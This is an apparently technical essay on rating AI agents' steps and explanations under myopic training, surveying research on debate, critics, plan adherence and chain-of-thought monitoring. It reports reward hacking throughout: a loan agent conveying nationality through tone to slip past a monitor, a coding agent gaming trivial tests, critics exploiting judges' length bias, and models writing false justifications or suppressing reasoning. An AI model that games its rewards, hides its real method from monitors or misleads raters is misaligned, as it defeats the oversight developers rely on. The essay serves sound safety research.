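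Most sacrifices are harder to check. Black has about 30 legal replies at each turn, so three replies in a row can go 27,000 ways. White can cover them all only if checks and captures leave Black few choices. Otherwise the line ends in a position that White only believes is better, and the rater has to judge it without proof.

### What other tasks lack

Nobody has a list of everything that can happen when an agent splits a database table, so the agent could answer every objection raised and still be wrong. For example, the nightly billing program may fail, a colleague's spreadsheet may turn out to depend on the old table, or the server may crash halfway through.

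The rules of chess also define what counts as winning, but in other tasks designers can rarely specify exactly what they want. A checker may therefore correctly confirm that a plan reaches its stated goal even though that goal is slightly wrong.

Chess players can also try a line on a second board and put the pieces back, whereas an agent can't unsend an email. A player who has found a forced checkmate will almost certainly play it, but proof that an agent could finish the database job doesn't show that it will. People can find that out only by comparing the agent's later steps with its stated plan.

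### Checking claims one at a time

A model other than the agent first rewrites the explanation as a list of separate statements. The checker then looks for evidence about each statement that the agent doesn't control, such as the code itself, and marks the statement as confirmed, refuted or unchecked. The rater gets the marked list instead of the agent's prose.

The checker also has to determine whether the confirmed claims are enough to make the step good. In the database example, the agent never wrote that no other program reads the table, so a checker that only splits the agent's text into claims will confirm every one and miss the billing program. The checker will add the missing claim to the list only if it considers what else must be true for the plan to work.

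In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of claim checking. Models argued about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the judges were told to trust only those. This prevents a model from passing off an invented quotation as real, but the model still chooses what to quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave human advisers certified quotations in a similar task. Among judges who heard from only one adviser, 52% of errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

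A checker that looks for manipulative writing also needs something to compare the text with. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) invented a research project with disappointing results and produced documents that pointed to the true cause. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to argue for the true cause or to mislead the reader into accepting a false one, with three levels of aggressiveness for the misleading arguments. The same model then scored the arguments for manipulation from 0 to 100, but was not told which instructions had produced them.

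| What the judge had | Average score, honest persuader | Average scores, misleading persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 5 | 48–64 |
| The documents, but not the answer | 29 | 37–63 |
| Neither | 41 | 24–31 |

When the judge had neither the answer nor the documents, it rated the honest persuader as the most manipulative. The documents helped, but the judge still rated the subtlest misleading persuader only eight points more manipulative than the honest one. Levy and colleagues call this work preliminary because it covers a single small environment. They also didn't test human readers. The practical lesson for developers is to give the checker the agent's logs and files along with its explanation.

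Even a complete list does not show whether the agent intends to rewrite the queries. That makes it harder to catch enough false explanations for the rater to prefer the split, which requires catching roughly 63% of them.

### A critic that gains when the plan fails

Developers can also reward a second model for finding the point at which the plan breaks down. The agent proposes a step and explains it. The critic reads both and writes its objection, for instance that the billing program will fail tonight. The rater reads the whole exchange and gives the agent a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and the critic gets

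$$r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems and learned to write the critiques. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the outcome.

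Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, 74.7% against 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, since developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

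In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. Its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost all problems. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it can also keep a critic from explaining a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it somehow. In step rating, a critic that could persuade the rater against any unusual first step would lead the agent to propose only familiar ones, which is the problem explanations were meant to solve.

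Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, without training anything on those verdicts. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract puzzles. One model answered and defended its answer, and in the debate condition a critic said whether it agreed and why. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two.

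The critic helped only when two conditions were both met: it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested its objections. In one failed pairing, between two open OpenAI models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of a sample of correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check a critic and rater for both conditions before relying on them.

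Where the critic did help, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In Cai and colleagues' tests, by contrast, explanations made judges more lenient in general. Further rounds of argument barely helped, so one critique per step may be enough if developers only want a better rating.

### One adviser or two

In what researchers call consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. An agent explaining its plan to a rater without a critic is close to this. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

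Khan and colleagues compared the two arrangements on questions about stories the judges hadn't read, as did Michael and colleagues. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about claims concerning COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The table gives the judges' accuracy. Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the consultancy group and the second is for the debate group.

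| Experiment | Judges | Without advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | People | 61.4%; 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3%; 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

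Debate did better in every row, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* puts its lead at 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate claims. Carro's debate group started well below chance, so part of its improvement may be a drift back towards 50%. The comparison also puts consultancy at a disadvantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the earlier studies, judges did worse with a consultant when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. An agent that usually proposes good steps would mislead its rater less often.

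A single adviser helped Khan's judges, who knew nothing about the stories, but not people who already had beliefs about COVID-19 or supersonic aircraft. Step raters are partly like Khan's judges because they don't know what the agent will do next. But Khan's advisers could prove some of their claims with quotations, and an agent can't quote steps it hasn't taken yet.

Khan and colleagues also had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one a second model found most persuasive, much like the selection in the earlier arithmetic on ratings. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the selection. This is good evidence for adding an opponent when training will make the agent more persuasive anyway, though the researchers only selected among arguments and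 didn't train the debaters.

Debate has also failed to help in several settings. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advisers with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving or refuting. In debates between humans, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases the judges got wrong, so the method depends on how capable the honest debater is.

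Debate also tends to help less when nothing is hidden from the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in mathematics, programming and logic than earlier studies had found with hidden texts. Carro and colleagues add that when no information is hidden, judges haven't consistently done better with debate than when answering the question on their own.

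Model judges gave mixed results in Carro's experiments, where Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a developer who saves money by using a small model to rate steps could make the ratings worse by adding a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, while stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

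Carro and colleagues got the best results from human raters by combining separate votes. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain. Several raters who score a step separately may therefore be more useful than a panel that has to agree.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

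In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can win even against a capable opponent, by making a long argument that is wrong but in which nobody, including the debater, can find the faulty step. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that the number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and says of each range that it contains no divisor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but finding out which one could take longer than anyone has. If the judge decides for the debater unless the opponent can name the false statement, the debater will nearly always win. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but most claims have no such test.

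The judge can't reject every such argument either, because an honest debater may also need a long argument whose steps the opponent can't all confirm. A step rater who rejected them all would again be giving low scores to complicated plans.

Long plans are vulnerable to this problem because they can depend on many claims that are each very likely to be true. If every claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a plan that needs 30 of them has a 55% chance of working, barely above the 54% at which splitting the table becomes the better choice. A plan that needs 50 of them has a 36% chance. A rater who checked the claims separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. The critic would be right to expect this longer plan to fail, but any one guess at which claim is false would be right only about 3% of the time, whereas the opponent in the chess example could have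 pointed to the capture on f7.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a remedy. Elasky and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk from arguments that persuade a judge who can hardly evaluate them. One model, the prover, splits its main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to name a false claim. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes and argues that the figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Given the 50 claims, an estimator could in effect answer "98% each, so 36% for the plan", and the prover would have to show where that estimate is wrong.

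Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras claim that an honest debater can win this game using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The plan with 50 claims is not stable. If each claim were 99% likely instead of 98%, the plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to 61%, and the rater should then approve it. A plan with a way to recover from each failed step would be closer to stable. The theorem is about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how well models would play the game after training or how many real plans are stable enough.

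### An assistant that hasn't read the explanation

An independent assistant can try to reconstruct the plan. Developers give it the task, the current state of the work and the proposed step, but withhold everything the agent wrote to justify the step. The assistant lists the step's possible purposes, works out the best continuation for each, and estimates how likely that continuation is to succeed. The rater reads this list and records a first score before seeing the agent's explanation.

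If the assistant has already found the agent's plan, the rater learns little from the explanation except that the agent claims to have that plan. If the assistant found no good use for the step, the rater knows which part of the explanation needs evidence. The assistant may also find the billing program, since nobody has pointed it to the reports page.

The agent's wording can't influence the assistant, and a rater who has already written down a first score can compare the explanation with it. This is close to the version of MONA in which the rater predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next, except that here the assistant helps with the prediction. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Cai's judges rejected more wrong answers when they were told to answer the question themselves before judging.

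Reconstruction works only if the assistant is strong enough to find the plan. A chess program would find the checkmate behind the queen's move, but an assistant that plays no better than the rater might detect only the loss of the queen, and so recommend the low score that the explanation was supposed to correct. The agent could also learn to propose steps that look like the start of a good plan, whether or not it would carry out the rest. The assistant can tell the rater what a competent agent might do after splitting the table, but it can't predict any better than the rater what this agent will do.

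### When the checker foresees the reward but not the trick

Developers might respond by using the strongest checker available. Farquhar and colleagues consider having a research team or a prediction market help rate the steps. In a prediction market, traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. They warn that even a correct forecast can lead the rater to reward the wrong thing.

Their example comes from a third test setting in the MONA paper. An agent rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully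 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

Traders who spotted this trick would correctly predict a high reward for the rewritten application. The market pays them for accurate predictions, so they have no reason to disclose that the reward would come from behaviour nobody wants. The rater would see a high price, give high approval, and unknowingly reinforce the trick.

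The market is a thought experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They let a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary and used the result as approval for the summary. Even under myopic training, the agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. This didn't happen when a model judged the summary without seeing the result.

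A checker that reports only a number can undo the protection that myopic training gives, even if the number is accurate. A research team could also report how the plan would earn its reward, but a rater who can't follow the plan, and so needs the team, may not be able to check that report either.

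## Holding the agent to the plan it stated

None of these checks can show that the agent will rewrite the queries after it splits the table. Developers can make this more likely by having raters give the later steps higher scores when the agent does what it said it would do. If that works, the rater of the first step has more reason to believe the plan.

### Rating the plan as a step of its own

In the simplest arrangement, the agent submits a plan before it touches the database. The plan might be to split the table by month, rewrite the four queries, run the nightly billing program on a copy, and switch the page to the new tables. One rater scores the plan, and later raters score each step by how well it matches the next item in the plan.

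Developers can then put most of their effort into rating the plan. A team could spend a day on that rating, and a cheap model could check that each step matches the plan. Under myopic training, the agent's only reward for writing the plan is the plan's score, so it gains nothing from a plan whose later steps would be easy to fake.

But if later raters check only whether each step matches the plan, approving the plan approves the whole strategy. In MONA's programming experiment, myopic training gave the agent no reason to combine ten copies of a trivial test with a program that does nothing. Suppose the agent had first submitted a plan containing both steps, worded well enough for a rater to approve it. Both steps would then score highly for matching the plan. Getting the plan approved would turn the multi-step hack into a single-step one, which myopic training doesn't prevent. Later raters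 therefore still need to judge whether each step is useful.

A whole plan is also harder to judge than one action. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough that no single step could do unacceptable damage. A plan does no damage until the agent carries it out, but approving it can commit raters to many steps at once.

Some evidence suggests that models judge whole plans poorly. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write plans for simulated household tasks, and a model scored the plans from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18. In one setting, the plans averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Most plans scored near the top, which limits how strongly the scores could correlate with success, and some good plans may have failed because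 the agent carried them out badly. Even so, a rater with these scores would have had little idea which tasks would succeed.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built separate model judges for different kinds of agent failure. The plan-quality judge was the least consistent across repeated runs. It found 52% of the human-marked planning errors with a hand-written prompt and 76% after software tuned the prompt.

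Approving only the next few steps would make the rater's job easier. Filan's examples from Go suggest that the next few moves are often enough to show the point of a strange first move.

### Keeping the plan on record

Developers can also leave the plan attached to the first step and show it to every later rater. Each rater scores the step's usefulness as before, then subtracts a penalty if the step departs from the plan and the agent hasn't given a good reason.

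Suppose the agent has split the table and its plan says it will now rewrite the four queries. The rater of step 2 would give this a 5. But the agent could instead just point the page at the newest month's table. The page would become fast immediately, and a rater who didn't notice that the older reports had disappeared would give this shortcut a 6. Training would then favour the shortcut unless the agent were penalised for departing from its plan. A penalty of 2 would reduce the shortcut's score to 4, below the 5 for the planned step.

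In general, the agent at step 2 learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_2, a) - \lambda D(a)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary rating, $\lambda$ is the penalty, and $D(a)$ is 1 for an unexplained departure and 0 otherwise. The planned move scores highest unless an alternative's rating is more than $\lambda$ higher.

Training at step 2 makes the agent more likely to keep the promise it made at step 1, "Next I will rewrite the queries", even though it gets no reward at step 1 for keeping it. In the earlier example, the rater should prefer the split to the cache only if the agent is at least 54% likely to finish. Since 60% of the agents that try to rebuild the page succeed, the agent would have to keep its promise about 90% of the time.

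A useful side effect of myopic training is that it removes one reason for the agent to write vague plans. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty at step 2 would also count against step 1, so the agent could avoid it by writing plans too vague for any later step to break. But a myopically trained agent may promise too much, because the later penalty doesn't count when it writes the plan. If none of the available moves fits an unrealistic plan, the penalty lowers every score equally and the agent learns nothing from it.

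The penalty also depends on raters recognizing departures. If they penalize a share $h$ of real departures and wrongly penalize a share $f$ of faithful steps, the planned move in the example wins only when

$$\lambda(h - f) > 1$$

With a penalty of 2, raters who catch 70% of departures but also mark down 30% of faithful steps would, on average, give the planned move 4.4 and the shortcut 4.6. The planned move would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 2.5.

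It would be sensible to store only the planned actions, without the arguments for them, because one persuasive passage from step 1 could otherwise influence every later rating.

### Penalizing step 1 for a broken promise

Developers could penalize the agent where it made the promise, by lowering the reward for step 1 if it takes the shortcut at step 2. But that reward would then depend on later events, and the agent at step 1 would gain from anything that made a later reviewer record the promise as kept. It could promise something vague, arrange the project so that very little work counts as keeping the promise, or change the log the reviewer will read. Myopic training is meant to remove incentives of this kind.

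A developer might try to avoid the problem by testing the promise on a frozen copy of the agent. After step 1, the copy would continue in an isolated test system, and step 1 would earn approval if the copy followed the plan. But the agent in MONA's loan experiment still hid nationality in its tone when approval came from a frozen model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues explain that using a frozen model removes the incentive to coordinate with the agent's later self, but not with the frozen model. An agent whose plans earned approval through a frozen copy could similarly learn wording that steers the copy.

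Another test showed how easily such coordination can start. The researchers took summaries from an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning and had an untrained model make the loan decisions from them. Early in training, the agent did little better with its own summaries than the untrained model did, because the hack worked mostly by exploiting how such a model already responds to tone. Later, the agent found signals that it could use better than the untrained model could. A frozen stand-in would therefore interfere with the later version of the hack but not with the earlier one.

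The agent also used hidden signals when open ones weren't penalized. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will state its real method just because nobody penalizes it for doing so.

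A better simulation wouldn't solve the problem, because a step could still earn approval without anyone understanding how it leads to the result. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator and the rater scores step 1 by the result, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Having the rater finish the task in the simulator is safer, but the agent can still gain by nudging the rater into completing a hack without realizing it.

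Approval can also draw on past outcomes without using the outcome of the step being rated. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled episodes from the grid with the camera. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack. Heath used the difference as the approval. Developers could similarly use old records to estimate how often agents carry out plans of a certain kind, and give that figure to the rater of step 1.

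Heath's study offers only weak support for this, since the agent mostly failed at the task. The preprint has not passed peer review, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath also didn't test approval based on played-out episodes, where the MONA researchers saw hacking return. It is still unknown how much outcome information approval can safely contain.

### How closely agents follow their own plans

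Agents usually carry out a decision they have just written down, but they follow longer plans much less reliably. Oota and colleagues had three open models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. The plan stayed in view, but nothing forced the models to follow it. A run counted as faithful only if a program could match every checkable step of the plan to the agent's actions in the stated order, though extra actions were allowed. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

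| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Web browsing | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Fixing software bugs | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |

On a fourth set of tasks, which used simulated websites, the agents kept to their plans more often, but the paper's figures for this set are inconsistent.

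The rates are far below the 90% that the database example requires, but the test is strict. An agent that carried out each step of a six-step plan with 79% probability, independently of the others, would fail it about three-quarters of the time. A missing or reordered step also doesn't always matter. The agents had not been trained with a penalty for departing from their plans, so these rates are roughly where such training would start.

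The measurement is unreliable. Two people checked 100 of the household runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well. If people can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, a penalty for departing from it will often fall on the wrong step.

Plans written in clearer categories may be easier to check. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The researchers supplied the plan, which usually had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. When two people and a program sorted 320 actions into phases, they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). Sorting one action is easier than judging an entire run, but the contrast suggests that agents should describe planned steps in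 terms a rater can match to visible actions, such as "rewrite the four queries in the reports page" rather than "adapt the page".

An agent may sometimes depart from its plan because it forgets it. As the agent works, error messages and file contents pile up after the plan, and the plan may have less influence on what it does next. Liu and colleagues tried repeating the plan every five steps. One of the four models then followed it more closely and the other three followed it about as well as before, but all four fixed more bugs. Reminders are easy to add and don't change the reward, so developers could try them before introducing a penalty.

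Software can also hand the agent one planned step at a time. When Oota and colleagues did this with fixed plans for the household tasks, the agents completed 86% to 93% of the planned steps within their limit on actions, but finished the whole plan in only 54% to 73% of tasks. Enforcing the order can stop an agent from departing from the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it.

Developers can also train agents to follow plans. In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model judge give each action 2 points for fully following the current step of a plan, 1 for partly following it and 0 for ignoring it. This resembles a departure penalty, but the agent also received a reward for finishing the task, so the training wasn't myopic. In a later stage, part of the reward for writing a plan depended on how well the agent's actions then followed it. The plan's reward therefore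 depended on later steps, as step 1's reward would if developers penalized that step for a broken promise.

With this method, a small Llama model averaged 70.4 on six sets of tasks, compared with 63.3 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The two training methods differed in several ways, and the same outside model provided the rewards, simulated the tasks and graded the results. The result is therefore encouraging for training agents with plans, but it doesn't show that rewarding adherence to the plan would work under MONA.

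### When the agent should change its plan

An agent often learns something after step 1 that makes its original plan a worse choice. Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the agent could revise after each step. Revision gave the higher success rate in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task set, including all three for household tasks. Fixed plans did better in the other five, though some of the differences were small. Revision doesn't always help, but a penalty that prevented it entirely would sometimes lower the success rate.

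Liu and colleagues found that following even a sensible plan sometimes kept an agent from fixing a bug. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, but each fixed a few that it had failed to fix with the plan. In the cases that recurred across repeated runs, the plan required the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug. The agent wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the program to make that test pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the models may have seen some of these bugs in training, so skipping the test might not work as well on new ones.

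In another condition, the researchers told agents to change the code before reproducing the bug. One coding model often reproduced the bug first anyway, which fit how it usually worked. Penalizing it for this would have pushed it toward the worse order.

The agent therefore needs a way to revise its plan without losing approval. It could submit the revision before departing from the plan, saying what it has learned and what it now intends to do. Jia and colleagues built judges that work similarly: one compares the agent's actions with the revised plan, and another checks whether the revision addresses whatever made it necessary.

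But every revision needs a new explanation, which gives the agent another chance to persuade its rater. In the example, the shortcut scores 6 if the rater accepts the agent's excuse and 4 otherwise. If the rater accepts it more than half the time, the shortcut averages more than 5 and training favours it again. Raters could ask for evidence that appeared after the agent wrote the plan, such as a failed test in the log. A claim like "I have found a simpler approach" shouldn't be enough on its own, since the agent could write that at any time.

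An agent can also follow a harmful plan exactly. Jia and colleagues score plan quality and plan adherence separately because an agent may strictly follow a plan that doesn't meet the user's request. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents could perform worse with a plan that lacked an important phase than with no plan.

Suppose the plan for the database never mentioned the nightly billing program, and the agent discovers at step 2 that it still reads the old table. The rater would give 6 for stopping to repair the billing program and 5 for continuing with the queries. These are the same ratings as before, so an automatic penalty of 2 would teach the agent to continue and let the billing fail. The rater has to waive the penalty when the agent shows the code that reads the old table. Developers could also exempt certain moves, such as stopping to ask a person, so that the agent is never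 penalized for departing from the plan to raise a problem.

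## Rewarding the explanation separately from the step

If raters mark down a step because the agent reports that the billing program reads the old table, a single score for step and explanation makes such reports rarer. Developers can keep showing explanations to the rater and change only what the rater's score reinforces. The update then uses two scores:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + (q-c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid s, a)$$

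Here $r$ is the explained rating, as before, and $q$ is a separate score for the explanation alone, with its own baseline $c$. Dropping the second term excludes the explanation from training.

### An explainer that never trains

A frozen explainer is a separate language model whose weights never change. It writes the explanation based on the task, the state of the work and the proposed step. The rater sees this explanation while scoring the step, and training reinforces only the agent's choice of step.

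In the earlier calculation, the highest-rated of 16 proposals gained 1.25 in quality and 1.25 in persuasiveness. Suppose half of the variance in persuasiveness comes from chance differences in wording, and half from the step itself, because some steps are easier to defend. With a frozen explainer, the agent can learn only the half of the persuasiveness gain that comes from the step, about 0.63, because the chance differences in wording won't carry over to the next explanation. The agent can still learn to prefer steps that this explainer happens to defend well.

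The explainer also needs access to the plan, because otherwise it has to predict the agent's next actions from the step alone. If the agent supplies notes, training will shape them, and their confident tone may carry over to the explanation. In MONA's loan experiment, a frozen model's decisions similarly followed the tone of the agent's summary. Developers could limit this by having the agent pick its next few actions from a fixed list, which leaves little room for persuasive wording, though the agent could still pick actions it won't take.

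### Leaving the text out of the update

Alternatively, the agent writes the explanation itself, and the algorithm skips those words when it adjusts the weights. The rater still gives a 2 to proposals that warn about the billing program and a 6 to those that don't, but this gap no longer directly trains the agent to drop the warning. If half the proposals include the warning, the step still earns an average of 4.

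However, the step itself can include persuasive text. A database command can contain a comment such as "tested, safe to run", and the algorithm will reinforce the comment along with the command. Wen and colleagues' coding model became more convincing without writing any argument. Developers would therefore have to strip comments and similar text before the rater sees the step.

If the agent writes the explanation before the step, the update makes it more likely to take the step after writing that particular text, so it can learn to act on its most persuasive arguments. Writing the explanation after the step avoids this.

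The hardest leak to close arises because the same weights produce the step and the explanation, so an update meant for one can change the other. An agent that learns to propose riskier steps may also start to describe risk differently, even though no score rewarded the description.

### What happens to reasoning that nobody grades

The nearest evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the safety evidence developers should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn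 to evade monitoring.

OpenAI already had a policy against grading this reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explained that the policy exists because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks well-behaved could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

Hiding the text from the grader does not keep it out of the update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, even if the grader read only the answer. Howe and Carroll's models learned self-justifying reasoning under such conditions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded them for following the hints.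 The models often wrote false justifications for their answers instead of mentioning the hints.

These experiments show that models rewarded for their conclusions can give misleading reasoning. They don't show how much of the effect would remain if the training update excluded the reasoning, because they didn't separate the influence of shared weights from direct reinforcement of the text. Developers could separate these influences by training two copies of an agent on the same ratings and including the explanation in the update for only one.

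Results from larger training runs are more reassuring, at least on average. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the models wrote less of it as training went on, and monitors did worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) later found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls such control an imperfect measure of monitorability, but expects more capable models to become harder to monitor.

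Developers have also let graders see the reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

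Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but thought it could miss rare effects. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored. If the grader marked down only those attempts, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goals, and the general monitorability score might not change. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the run was so large that even this share could amount to a lot of training. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements.

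The same problem could affect plan explanations. An agent might need to warn about a forgotten billing program in only one job out of a thousand. If it stopped giving that warning, a developer who measured the average accuracy of its explanations could easily miss the change.

Reasoning can mislead its readers even when nobody deliberately grades it. Exame also describes a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The result is therefore only a warning that ungraded text isn't necessarily safe to show to a rater. In other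 tests that Exame mentions, reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed.

Confining updates to separate parameters might address the problem of shared weights. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this for updates from detected reward hacks, then removed those parameters after training. This prevented hacks that the monitors had missed as well as those they had caught, although the tests used only small models and simple monitors.

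Developers could put everything the agent learns from step ratings into removable parameters and switch them off whenever it explains its plan. But the explanation would then come from the model as it was before that training, which is another frozen explainer. It would lack information about what the trained agent had learned to do next. Sharing weights lets training distort the explanation, but the agent may need those shared weights to describe its own plan.

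### A separate reward for accuracy

Leaving explanations out of training doesn't make them better. For that, developers need a value of $q$ that rises when an explanation leads the rater to a more accurate rating. They could use practice tasks on which they already know the step's value $V$, and score the explanation by

$$q = -(r - V)^2$$

When a fluent explanation moves the credulous rater's rating of the database step from 0.9 to 7.4, the average squared error rises from about 35 to about 78. The explanation therefore earns less reward for accuracy, even though it increases the rater's approval.

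Accurate explanations can also change which steps the agent prefers. If this reward makes the billing warning appear every time, the average rating for splitting the table falls from 4 to 2, and the agent then prefers the cache, which is rated 4. This is a good result if the warning describes a real problem, but raters who overreact to warnings would still turn the agent away from good steps.

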